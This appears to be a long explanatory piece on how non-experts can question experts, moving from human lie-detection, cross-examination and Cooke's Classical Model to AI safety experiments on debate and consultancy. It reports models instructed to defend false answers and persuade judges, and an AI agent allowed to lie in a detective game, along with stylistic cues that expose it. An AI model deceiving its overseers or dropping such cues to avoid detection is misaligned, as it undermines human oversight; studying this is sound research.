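Some newer research relies on measurements instead of the interviewer's impressions. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies* combines unexpected questions about a person's identity with measurements of errors and of the delay before each reply. Investigators could take the timings from ordinary audio recordings, even of old interviews. Interviewees may know they are being recorded but are unlikely to expect anyone to time their replies.

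### Getting a commitment before revealing evidence

A judge who already has some relevant evidence can do better by keeping quiet about it at first. This is called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose that the patient has obtained the report on her scan, which names a colleague of the surgeon as the person who read it. If she shows it to him and then asks who read the scan, he will naturally name the colleague, whether or not he is honest. She should instead proceed in this order:

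1. She asks him to explain how he reached his diagnosis, without mentioning the report.
2. She asks who read the scan, and whether he looked at it himself before seeing anyone else's opinion.
3. Once he has committed himself, she shows him the report and asks him to explain any contradiction.

An honest surgeon will probably mention his colleague's involvement because he has no reason to hide it, while a dishonest one has to decide what to admit without knowing what his questioner can check. This seed question tests the surgeon's honesty about what he did, not his medical competence.

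Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), a summary of Levine's review, reports 85% accuracy for withholding evidence in this way, compared with up to 77% for expert questioning in general. Background knowledge also helps people who only watch the interviews. Useful context raised their accuracy to as much as 75% in several experiments, and in a 2001 study college students reached 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. A judge with no surgical training can still learn how a clinic works, which may be enough to notice an impossible story.

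Van Beek, Bull and Chen (2021), in *When the Evidence Is Incorrect*, report that a growing body of research favours revealing evidence late or gradually over revealing it early or not at all. They warn that experimenters usually make sure the evidence is correct, but an investigator may have a mistaken witness or a faulty forensic test. In a registry of 398 wrongful convictions in Britain, 39% involved incorrect witness testimony and 19% involved false or misleading forensic evidence.

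Van Beek and colleagues tested what happens when evidence is wrong by having 50 police interviewers question students about the theft of a teacher's phone. Some students had taken the phone, and others had only picked it up and dropped it. The interviewers' evidence included a witness statement that they didn't know was false. When the students disputed the statement, only 11 interviewers followed up the correction, while 35 gave no sign of what they would do with it and four dismissed it outright. More experienced interviewers, and those with the full interview training, were less likely to follow it up.

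A patient could make the same mistake. The report might name the wrong doctor, or the surgeon might have looked at the scan later without recording it. When his answer contradicts the report, she still has to find out whether he is lying, he misremembers or the report is wrong.

### Mistaken experts and fluent models

These experiments all test whether someone is lying about something they did or intend to do. A surgeon who sincerely misread a scan isn't hiding anything, and he can describe where he sat and when he looked at the scan as readily as a surgeon who read it correctly.

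In Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment, readers accepted 67% of honest accounts and 30% of lies when the questions were about places and times. If a judge did equally well with surgeons and all false recommendations came from liars, accepting a surgeon's account would raise her confidence in the recommendation from 50% to 69%. If half of the false recommendations came from mistaken surgeons, whose accounts she accepted at the same 67% rate, her confidence would rise only to 58%.

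Asking how the answerer reached the answer is more useful here. "Explain how you knew the right answer" helped to expose cheats in the trivia game because they had to invent a reason. A sincerely mistaken surgeon will give his real reason, which may be a colleague's opinion or an old scan. The patient can then look for the mistake there, though she may not recognise a bad reason.

A language model differs from a human liar in other ways. It can write a detailed description of a restaurant in seconds, so an unexpected question about the seating may not strain it as it would a person. Human liars who avoid detail do so for fear of giving an interviewer something to check, but a model may supply plenty of detail whether or not it is true. Its fluency may also mislead judges who associate lying with incompetence. Experiments in which people interrogate deceptive models can test these differences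 directly.

Getting someone to commit to an account before revealing the evidence depends less on human psychology. Suppose a model says it consulted three medical guidelines, and the software has kept a log of every page the model opened. The judge can ask which guidelines it read and what each one recommended, then compare the answers with the log. If the model opened only one, its account is false, whether it was lying or had lost track. The judge should make sure the model cannot read the log before it answers.

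## Questioning experts in court and in formal interviews

Questions that catch liars do little to expose a sincere expert who is wrong. Lawyers often face such experts, so they learn to attack the methods behind an opinion as well as the person giving it. Researchers who collect estimates from experts instead test them on questions with known answers, or ask them to explain step by step how they reached a judgement.

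### What a cross-examiner tries to do

*How to cross-examine forensic scientists* (Edmond, Martire and colleagues, 2014) advises defence lawyers on questioning experts who compare fingerprints, voices, bite marks and similar traces. A lawyer can begin by asking the expert whether he accepts that a technique should be tested before anyone relies on it, and he can hardly say no. She then asks which studies tested the technique he used. The order matters, as it does in the strategic use of evidence, because an expert who has already agreed that testing is needed can't dismiss such studies as unnecessary if he can't name any.

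To expose the limits of his method, she can also ask whether anyone has tested him on cases where the correct answer was known, and whether another analyst using the same technique might reach a different conclusion. Past convictions don't count as tests, because a guilty verdict doesn't prove that the expert was right. Skill in a related field doesn't count either, since a podiatrist may be very good at treating feet and still be unable to identify a suspect by his walk.

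Finally, she can try to show that the expert is biased, for example by asking what he had heard about the suspect before doing his analysis, or how much he earns from testifying.

Experts often respond to questions about accuracy by citing their qualifications, their experience or their previous court appearances. Edmond and colleagues point out that none of these shows that a technique works, and they warn lawyers not to let the expert change the subject. To follow this advice, a lawyer usually has to read the research and consult other scientists, and should ideally meet the expert before the trial.

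The jurors who decide the case have done none of this, so they are in much the same position as Goldman's novice. The lawyer who chooses the questions is trying to win, and she will attack a sound expert as readily as an unsound one. Her questions help the jurors only if sound experts look better than unsound ones after answering them.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable expert evidence out of trials, but it also relied heavily on cross-examination to help protect jurors from any that got in. This assumes that lawyers can find the flaws. In *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013), 95 lawyers read about an intelligence test that a psychologist had given a child, then wrote questions for the psychologist. In one version, the psychologist's expectations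 about the child could have influenced the result. Only 34% of the lawyers who read that version asked about the problem. Some lawyers also mistook the test's reliability figures, which measure how consistent its scores are, for error rates.

### Better judgement or general distrust

Cross-examination can make jurors reject more unsound expert testimony without making them any better at recognising it. In an invented example, jurors accept 80% of sound testimony and 60% of unsound testimony without cross-examination. If cross-examination lowers only the second rate, to 30%, it has helped them tell the two apart. If it lowers the rates to 40% and 30%, jurors accept just as little unsound testimony, but only because they distrust all experts more. They are still 1.33 times as likely to accept sound testimony as unsound testimony, and they now reject 60% of sound testimony instead of 20%.

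To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to ask sound and unsound experts similar questions. Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Kovera did this in an experiment published in 2015. Students acting as jurors heard an expert describe a study of eyewitnesses that either had or lacked a control group, meaning a comparison group that did not get the treatment being tested. The lawyer either questioned the expert closely about the science or only attacked his credentials.

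According to Austin, students who heard the scientific questions rated the study with a control group as more valid than the one without. Those who heard only the attack on credentials gave both studies high ratings. The scientific questions therefore helped students tell the stronger study from the weaker one, but did not change the verdicts. The students may also have learned about control groups in their psychology courses.

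The next test was harder. Austin, by then publishing as Chorn, and Kovera reported in 2019 on 192 mock jurors from the general public who watched a video of a civil trial with expert testimony. A former pupil was suing a school board that had put him in remedial classes after a psychologist measured his IQ at 74, one point below the legal cut-off. There were three versions of her evidence:

- The test was highly reliable, and she gave it to every child without knowing what score to expect.
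- The test was highly reliable, but she gave it only to children the school thought might need remedial classes, so her expectations could have affected the scores.
- She had no such expectations, but the test was less reliable.

Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that asking a psychologist scientific questions did not help jurors evaluate the validity or reliability of her test. Some jurors heard a lawyer attack only her credibility and the general idea of measuring intelligence. Others also heard a lawyer or the judge question her about reliability and bias, and heard her admit that her expectations could have made the test invalid.

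The type of flaw probably explains part of the difference. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) tested whether mock jurors would notice three flaws in a study: a missing control group, a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) and bias from the experimenter's expectations. Only the missing control group lowered their ratings of the evidence. Cross-examination may work best on flaws that jurors already partly recognize.

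The IQ trial also gave jurors less reason to change their minds. The less reliable test had a reliability of 0.70 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and the psychologist described this as average. A juror could understand that and still think the test was good enough. Jurors in every version of the trial also had some reason to doubt the first score, because later tests had put the pupil's intelligence at average.

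### Opposing experts

When two experts disagree, jurors can compare them. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had 192 students form 32 juries and listen to a trial about whether industrial chemicals had caused a worker's cancer. One expert described a well-designed study of rats. The other described a study that had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer-reviewed. Lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, fees and how often they testified for each side. Half of the juries also heard questions exposing the flaws in the weak study.

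The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after discussing the case.

| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Time of rating | Strong expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and similar matters only | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Credentials and similar matters only | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Also the flaws in his research | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 |
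| Also the flaws in his research | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Right after hearing about the flaws, jurors rated the two experts almost equally. The large gap appeared only after the jurors had talked to each other. The strong expert's rating rose during the discussion while the weak expert's fell, so the jurors had not simply become suspicious of all experts. The effect on their verdicts was weaker. After discussion, their average confidence in the verdict that the better study supported was 17.5 on a 22-point scale with the extra questions and 16.5 without them.

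But the lawyers never questioned the strong expert about his methods. Jurors could have chosen correctly just by trusting the expert whose research nobody had criticised. Austin made the same objection to an earlier experiment with 55 students, which the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises. In a real trial, a competent lawyer would look for flaws in both studies, and jurors would have to decide which flaws mattered.

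Hearing from a second expert does not reliably solve this problem. Kovera says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* that opposing testimony generally made jurors doubt both experts. The exception was an experiment in which the second expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the first expert's study and explain why they undermined his conclusions.

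### Questions about subjectivity and bias

In an experiment by Thompson and Scurich (2019), reported in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, jurors at a county courthouse considered a case in which a dentist testified that a suspect's teeth matched a bite mark. They found him less credible, and were less likely to convict, when he admitted that the match rested on his own judgement or that he had seen irrelevant information that might have biased him.

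Knowt's *Study Notes*, an anonymous summary of the paper, reports that 225 jurors took part and that half of the versions of the case included ten questions about subjectivity, ending with "So it's a match because you say it's a match?" The experimenters also varied what the dentist knew about a note calling the suspect a gang member. In one version he had seen the note and taken it into account, in another he had seen it but said he ignored it, and in a third he had worked under a procedure that kept it from him. In a fourth version, nobody raised the subject.

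The odds of a conviction were reportedly about nine times as high without the questions about subjectivity, although the plausible range is 2.6 to 32. Jurors found the dentist most credible when the procedure had kept the note about a gang member from him, even more so than when nobody mentioned the note. They therefore recognised a real difference in how he had worked. Such a note may be easier to recognise as a source of bias than a psychologist's expectations about a child's IQ.

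Yet Edmond and colleagues report that dentists generally cannot identify people from bite marks. Keeping the note from the dentist removes one source of error but doesn't make the comparison reliable. Jurors who trusted him more because of this precaution gave extra weight to evidence that deserved very little. To learn this, they would have needed to hear how often such experts are right in tests where the tester knows the answer.

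### Cooke's seed questions

Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model to measure how well experts estimate. Several experts estimate quantities that nobody knows yet, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They also answer seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Their performance on the seed questions determines how much weight their other estimates receive.

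*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains that experts should be able to answer the seed questions with ranges that reliably contain most of the true values. The experts don't have to know the answers themselves. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions from the experts' own field, preferably about events that have not happened yet, although these questions are harder to write.

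Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. For each question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
2. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty correctly, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into them.
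3. The analyst compares these percentages with the actual results and calculates an accuracy score.
4. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher when her ranges are narrower.
5. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but it is zero if her accuracy score is below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off at the level that gives the best score for the experts' combined estimates.

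The accuracy score is based on the statistic

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell into an interval, p is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four intervals. The score is the probability that an expert who judged her uncertainty perfectly would get a T at least this large by chance. With 20 seed questions, and results split evenly above and below the middle estimates, the scores are as follows.

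| True values outside the expert's 90% ranges | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.24 |
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An expert who gives very wide ranges loses some accuracy as well as information, because two of the 20 values should have fallen outside. The penalty for overconfidence is much larger. If two experts give equally narrow ranges, the one with six misses gets a tenth of the weight of the one with two. Unlike ordinary seed questions, which test whether an expert knows the answer, Cooke's test whether she knows how wrong she might be, so they are well suited to catching sincere overconfidence.

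### How well Cooke's method works

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early comparison across 45 studies in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44. But the researchers judged the results by the product of accuracy and information, which the method also uses to set the weights, and they used the same seed questions for both. The comparison therefore didn't test how well the weights work on new questions.

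A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* describes a review by Eggstaff and colleagues that did this with every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and calls the results favourable to Cooke's method. In a 2017 analysis of 33 newer studies, Abigail Colson and Cooke found that his weights did better than equal weights in 26 when tested on questions not used to set them. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on accuracy alone. A judge who mainly wants to avoid false confidence might therefore prefer equal weights.

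Calleo also points out that the accuracy score treats the seed questions as independent, even though analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If an unexpected recession affects every region, an expert who was wrong only about the recession will seem to have made many separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. Calleo's baseline estimates suggest that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

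Researchers have also used seed questions to decide how much to trust different language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that this approach helped most when some of the models were unreliable. When all of them were strong, a simple majority vote was competitive.

An analyst who has no known answers to compare an expert's answers with can still check whether they are consistent with each other. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes a study in which experts rated several sources of uncertainty by their effect on a conclusion, then divided poker chips among the same sources to show how much they would pay to eliminate each one. An expert whose two rankings match could still be sincerely mistaken, as with any consistency check.

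### Reconstructing a decision

Scores show how far to trust an expert but not where a particular judgement went wrong. For that, an interviewer can use the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying firefighters. It usually has four stages:

1. The expert chooses a difficult case from his own experience and describes it from beginning to end.
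2. The interviewer retells the story, and together they build a timeline and mark each point where he made a decision or changed his mind.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what he noticed, what he expected to happen and what else he considered.
4. The interviewer then changes the facts. What would he have done if one detail had been different, and what mistake might a beginner have made?

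Klein found that experienced fire commanders often recognised a familiar type of situation and acted without comparing alternatives. If an interviewer asks such a commander why he rejected the other options, he may invent a reason. Asking what he saw is more likely to reveal the basis of his decision.

A patient could use the same approach by asking her surgeon when he first suspected her gallbladder was the problem and what he had seen by then. She may learn that he made up his mind before looking at the scan, which is useful to know even though he wasn't trying to hide it.

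The method depends on the expert's memory and goodwill, though. Klein and his colleagues wanted to learn from skilled people, not to find out which of them were wrong.

### When explaining lowers confidence

Asking for an explanation may also change the expert's own mind. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people often overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

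People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found this illusion in experts as well as novices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total (*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024).

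The wording of a question matters because people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works probably wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. A surgeon could likewise answer "How does this operation help?" by saying it stops the pain. The patient would learn more by asking what on the scan shows that her gallbladder is causing the pain, and what else could produce the same picture.

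If a sincere surgeon gets stuck halfway through his explanation, he may realise that he was relying on a colleague's word or skipping a step. But a drop in his confidence does not necessarily mean that he is wrong. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) replicated the original effect and found that it spreads. In the first experiment, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. Two further experiments included a comparison group that copied out a text instead, and explaining one thing again lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. Trying to explain a zip, for example, made people less sure that they understood how snow forms.

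Explaining therefore seems to make people more modest in general, not only about the gap they have discovered. These experiments measured how well people thought they understood something, not whether people with false beliefs lost more confidence than people with true ones. If surgeons who are right and surgeons who are wrong become equally hesitant, their hesitation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the patient tell them apart. A dishonest surgeon can also keep sounding confident. The content of the explanation may still help, because a missing step gives the patient something specific to ask about.

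The patient can fall for the same illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one, and that this may become more common as information gets easier to obtain. She can guard against it by explaining the diagnosis back to the surgeon in her own words. Wherever she gets stuck, she should ask him what comes next and how he knows.

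## Experiments with human judges

A patient who questions her surgeon seldom finds out whether her questions worked. Researchers can measure whether questioning works by telling an expert which answer to defend and counting how often a less informed judge picks the correct answer. Most of these experiments come from AI safety research, and the expert is either a person or an AI model.

### Stories the judge cannot read

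Michael and colleagues set the pattern for the later experiments. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as experts and judges. The expert could read a science fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing the story. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Judges could rarely guess which was right, so nearly all of them began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance.

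In the consultancies, judges wrote their own questions. The expert, called the consultant, could quote up to 500 characters of the story in each reply, and the software highlighted words that came directly from it. The judge could therefore be sure that the quoted words were in the story, but the consultant chose which ones to quote and could lie about everything else.

After each reply, the judge stated how probable each answer was and decided whether to go on. The final score was

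score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who continues three times and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores −0.30, while one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores −3.47. Judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. If their probabilities are accurate, another round is worth its cost only when its expected information gain is at least 0.05 bits.

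Judges chose the right answer in 74% of the 96 consultancies with human consultants and in 84% of the 154 debates between humans. They could ask questions in both. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. If consultants defended true and false answers equally often, as planned, judges must have accepted about 88% of the true ones. A judge was then about 2.2 times as likely to accept a true answer as a false one, so seeing a judge accept an answer would raise an onlooker's confidence in it from 50% to 69%.

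The judges were also overconfident. Their average score in these consultancies was −1.24, worse than if they had answered 50% every time without asking any questions. In debates they averaged −0.89 and needed fewer rounds (2.7 versus 4).

When GPT-4, a model from 2023, was the consultant, judges accepted only 13% of its false answers. It argued badly for them, and its clumsy lies showed judges that the answers were false. But judges also accepted only 74% of its true answers, perhaps because judges who caught no lie still couldn't be sure there was none.

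Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges reached wrong verdicts. In 52% of the human consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges followed a false hunch in 24% and missed a clear argument in 20%.

A story about a Russian spy who sells weapons to two Cubans shows how a second expert helps. Judges had to decide why he sold them the weapons. The true answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the honest expert quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car. In the consultancy, the only expert was defending the false answer and had no reason to mention the invoice. The judge could hardly ask about an invoice they had never heard of, and did not reach the right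 answer.

### An interrogation that worked

One judge did get the consultant to reveal the evidence, in a consultancy that Michael and colleagues print and describe as atypical. The story, *Muck Man*, is about "changelings", people whose bodies doctors have altered so that they can live on other planets. The judge had to decide whether the main benefit of becoming one was superhuman powers, or efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, the wrong answer. The judge initially gave that answer a 45% chance of being right.

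The consultant's first message included a fragment about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge asked for more of the passage and asked what someone defending the other answer would argue. The consultant conceded that the hero wanted a shorter sentence but called this a secondary benefit. When the judge asked for examples of powers, the consultant quoted passages about bodies that could glide or jump like a grasshopper. The quotations were genuine, and they raised the judge's confidence in the false answer from 50% to 70%.

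The judge then asked what came directly before one of these quotations. The new text mentioned a man "assigned to his case", which made the judge suspicious and lowered their confidence in the false answer to 55%. The judge next asked whether anyone who wasn't a prisoner had become a changeling. The consultant replied that the process was always voluntary and quoted a line about men paying for bigger muscles, and the judge's confidence in the false answer rose to 75%.

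Next, the judge asked for the text between two passages that the consultant had quoted. This text described a law that let a convict spend one year as a changeling instead of five in custody. The judge, now at 65%, listed four more gaps by their position in the story and ranked them by importance. The consultant replied with text revealing that high pay had attracted few workers, which was why the companies needed convicts. The judge eventually chose the right answer.

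The open questions let the consultant choose his evidence, and he chose it well. Asking for a specific passage removed that choice, although he could still say he had run out of space. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon quotes one sentence from a scan report can ask to see the sentences before and after it.

This took many replies. After four, the average length of a human consultancy, the judge still thought the false answer more likely than not. After six, the judge was further from the truth than before asking anything and had lost 0.3 points for continuing.

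In feedback sessions, the participants collected tactics like these:

- Name the passages to be quoted, including some chosen at random from parts of the story that the consultant has not mentioned.
- Ask for evidence against the other answer. A dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence in its favour can simply say that there is none.
- Describe how the other answer might be true and let the consultant try to refute it, which may expose a lie.
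- Do not trust a consultant just because he answers politely and in full.

Judges questioning GPT-4 found it useful to ask for a summary of the whole story or to ask about the other answer, because the model's replies often revealed when it was defending the wrong answer. These are the judges' impressions after many games. Michael and colleagues did not randomly assign tactics to judges, so nobody knows how much each one helps.

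### More persuasive consultants

GPT-4 lied clumsily, which leaves open what happens when a model becomes better at persuading. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection, with models as the experts. The judge asks questions over three rounds in their consultancies but only reads the finished exchange in ordinary debates. They also describe an interactive debate, in which the judge can comment after each round, ask for clarification or direct a question to either side.

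People with no expert to consult got 60% of the questions right. Accuracy was 78% when they consulted one unreliable expert (consultancy) and 88% when they heard two (debate). The comparison does not show how much the judges' questioning contributed, because consultancy and debate also differ in the number of experts.

Khan and colleagues made the experts more persuasive by having each one write several versions of an argument and having another model pick the version most likely to convince a judge. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. As consultants became more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because persuasiveness helped consultants defending false answers more than those defending true ones. In debates, the judge became more accurate as the experts became more persuasive. GPT-4 got 13% of false answers past the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment. If human judges react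 the same way as GPT-4-Turbo, that figure is a poor guide to how often a newer model would fool them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Patients, jurors and voters often already have opinions about the matters they must judge, unlike people judging answers about an obscure story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Both groups judged claims, for example that cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

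In both consultancies and debates, the judges had to write a question or comment of at least 50 characters in each of three rounds. The expert was the model GPT-4o, which could cite web pages, but the researchers had supplied it with misinformation as well as reliable sources. The judges could not consult the underlying research.

Questioning a consultant did not make the judges more accurate. They were right 61.4% of the time before the consultancies and 60.0% afterwards. In debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. But Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the original judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so some of debate's advantage may come from better judges.

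The table shows what went wrong in the 448 consultancies by giving the share of judges who believed the answer the consultant was defending.

| Consultant's answer | Before questioning | After questioning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 62% | 84% |
| False | 39% | 63% |

Talking to the consultant made judges 22 percentage points more likely to believe a true answer and 24 points more likely to believe a false one. They became more trusting but no better at telling true answers from false ones. A judge's acceptance of an answer was weaker evidence that it was true after the conversation (a likelihood ratio of 1.3) than before it (1.6).

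The judges were also overconfident. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so a lower score is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, might explain part of this. When a consultant defended a false answer that the judge already believed, 81% of judges still believed it at the end. Among mainstream judges in this position, only four out of 43 corrected themselves. These figures don't show whether the judges asked easier questions of a consultant who agreed with them or heard nothing that would make them doubt the answer.

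Judges changed their answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often led to resistance. Judges gave up a wrong answer 75% of the time when the consultant was right, and a right answer 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. They were therefore somewhat better at assessing an expert who contradicted them than one who agreed with them. So a patient who already agrees with her surgeon that she needs an operation has particular reason to ask for the case against it.

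### Asking questions and reading debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested participants on less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that roughly half began with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft has ever flown reliably is likely to give the wrong answer to a question about American policy on supersonic flights. The participants were not allowed to look anything up.

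Of the 507 human judgments, 80 came from consultancies, in which people asked Claude Opus 4.5 their own questions over three rounds. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They changed their answer in 34 cases, 16 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, which is about the split expected by chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Another 92 people read a finished debate between two copies of the same model and asked no questions. Nineteen corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one, so accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This group started with more errors to correct than the other group. The two groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, a gap that samples of this size would produce by chance about a quarter of the time.

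Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining several judges. When they grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority's answer, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate made them more confident but not more accurate. A patient who wants her friends' advice might therefore ask each of them separately.

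The next table compares the four experiments. The starting figure is the judges' accuracy before they heard from an expert. For Khan and colleagues, it is the judges' accuracy without an expert.

| Experiment | Judge's part in consultancy | Accuracy in consultancy | Judge's part in debate | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Wrote questions | About 50% → 74% | Wrote questions | About 50% → 84% |
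| Khan and colleagues | Asks questions | 60% → 78% | Reads, or comments in the interactive version | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Wrote questions or comments | 61% → 60% | Wrote questions or comments | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Wrote questions | 51% → 49% | Read a transcript | 41% → 58% |

Consultancy helped in the two experiments with hidden stories but not in the other two. The most likely reason is that judges in the story experiments could demand quotations that were guaranteed to be genuine. The other judges could only ask the consultant to say more, which a fluent model can always do. But the experiments differ in other ways too. The judges in the first one were practised debaters who learned the right answer after every session, whereas Rahman's and Carro's were recruited online, and many had mistaken beliefs to overcome.

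In all four experiments, the experts who argued for false answers did so because the researchers had told them to. The results therefore don't show how well a judge can question an expert who is honestly mistaken. Such an expert would have no reason to hide the invoice in the spy story, but might have overlooked it.

### Which questions players choose

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at an Italian science festival that recorded which kinds of question people favour when left to themselves. Visitors played detective, typing questions to two AI agents about an incident such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both agents were run by the model GPT-4.1. One had instructions to tell the truth, while the other was guilty and was allowed but not required to lie. Players could ask each agent up to four questions, and could have another model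 suggest one. They then chose which agent to shut off.

Players picked the guilty agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. That is probably better than chance, but it is close to the 54% that people achieve when judging human liars. Players did best on the email case (59.9%) and worst on the one where the guilty agent impersonated a superhero (46.7%), although differences of this size between the three cases could be due to chance.

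Asking more questions did not clearly improve players' accuracy. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average. In 65% of games, players asked both agents largely the same questions, which made no significant difference to accuracy either. The table shows the results for three other kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Share of games | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
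|---|---|---|---|
| Direct accusation, such as "you are lying" | 37% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Question about a specific fact of the case | 43% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asking what the other agent would say | 7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

The last kind comes from an old riddle about two guards, one of whom always lies. The trick works in the riddle because the liar has no choice, but the guilty agent could either lie or tell the truth, so its logic did not apply. Only 28 players tried it, too few to show whether it helped in some other way.

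Players who made an accusation, which is a direct honesty question, did no better than a coin toss. Candussio and colleagues suggest that these players had already settled on a suspect and were trying to confirm their suspicion, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. However, even if accusations made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

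A more basic problem is that the players chose their own questions. Players who were lost may have accused an agent out of desperation more often than players who had spotted a contradiction and had no need to accuse anyone. The lost players would have done worse even if accusing were harmless. Accusations may also have been more common among younger players or in harder cases. To find out whether accusing causes mistakes, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group of players to accuse and compare them with the rest.

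The same caution applies to the number of questions. Players could stop whenever they liked, and those who found a giveaway early had little reason to continue. The players who used all eight questions may have had the most confusing games, in which case the extra questions could have helped them reach the average.

### Clues in the style of the replies

The players did not use all the information in the agents' replies. The guilty agent asked the player a question in return three times as often as the truthful one. It used a hedging word such as "perhaps" in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the truthful agent, and its replies were slightly shorter.

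Candussio and colleagues fitted a simple statistical formula to these features and tested it on games not used to fit it. It identified the guilty agent 75.6% of the time, 19 percentage points better than the players. Always choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games.

The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the formula was fitted to hundreds of other games in which the guilty agent was known, while festival visitors had no such training. The clues may also be specific to GPT-4.1 under these instructions in Italian, and a model that had information about them could stop hedging and write longer replies.

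Hedging would be a particularly bad clue for judging experts. The truthful agent knew it was innocent, so it had little to be unsure about. An honest surgeon often has doubts, and a patient who had learned from this game to distrust "perhaps" would choose a surgeon who admitted no doubts over one who did.

### When the judge is a model

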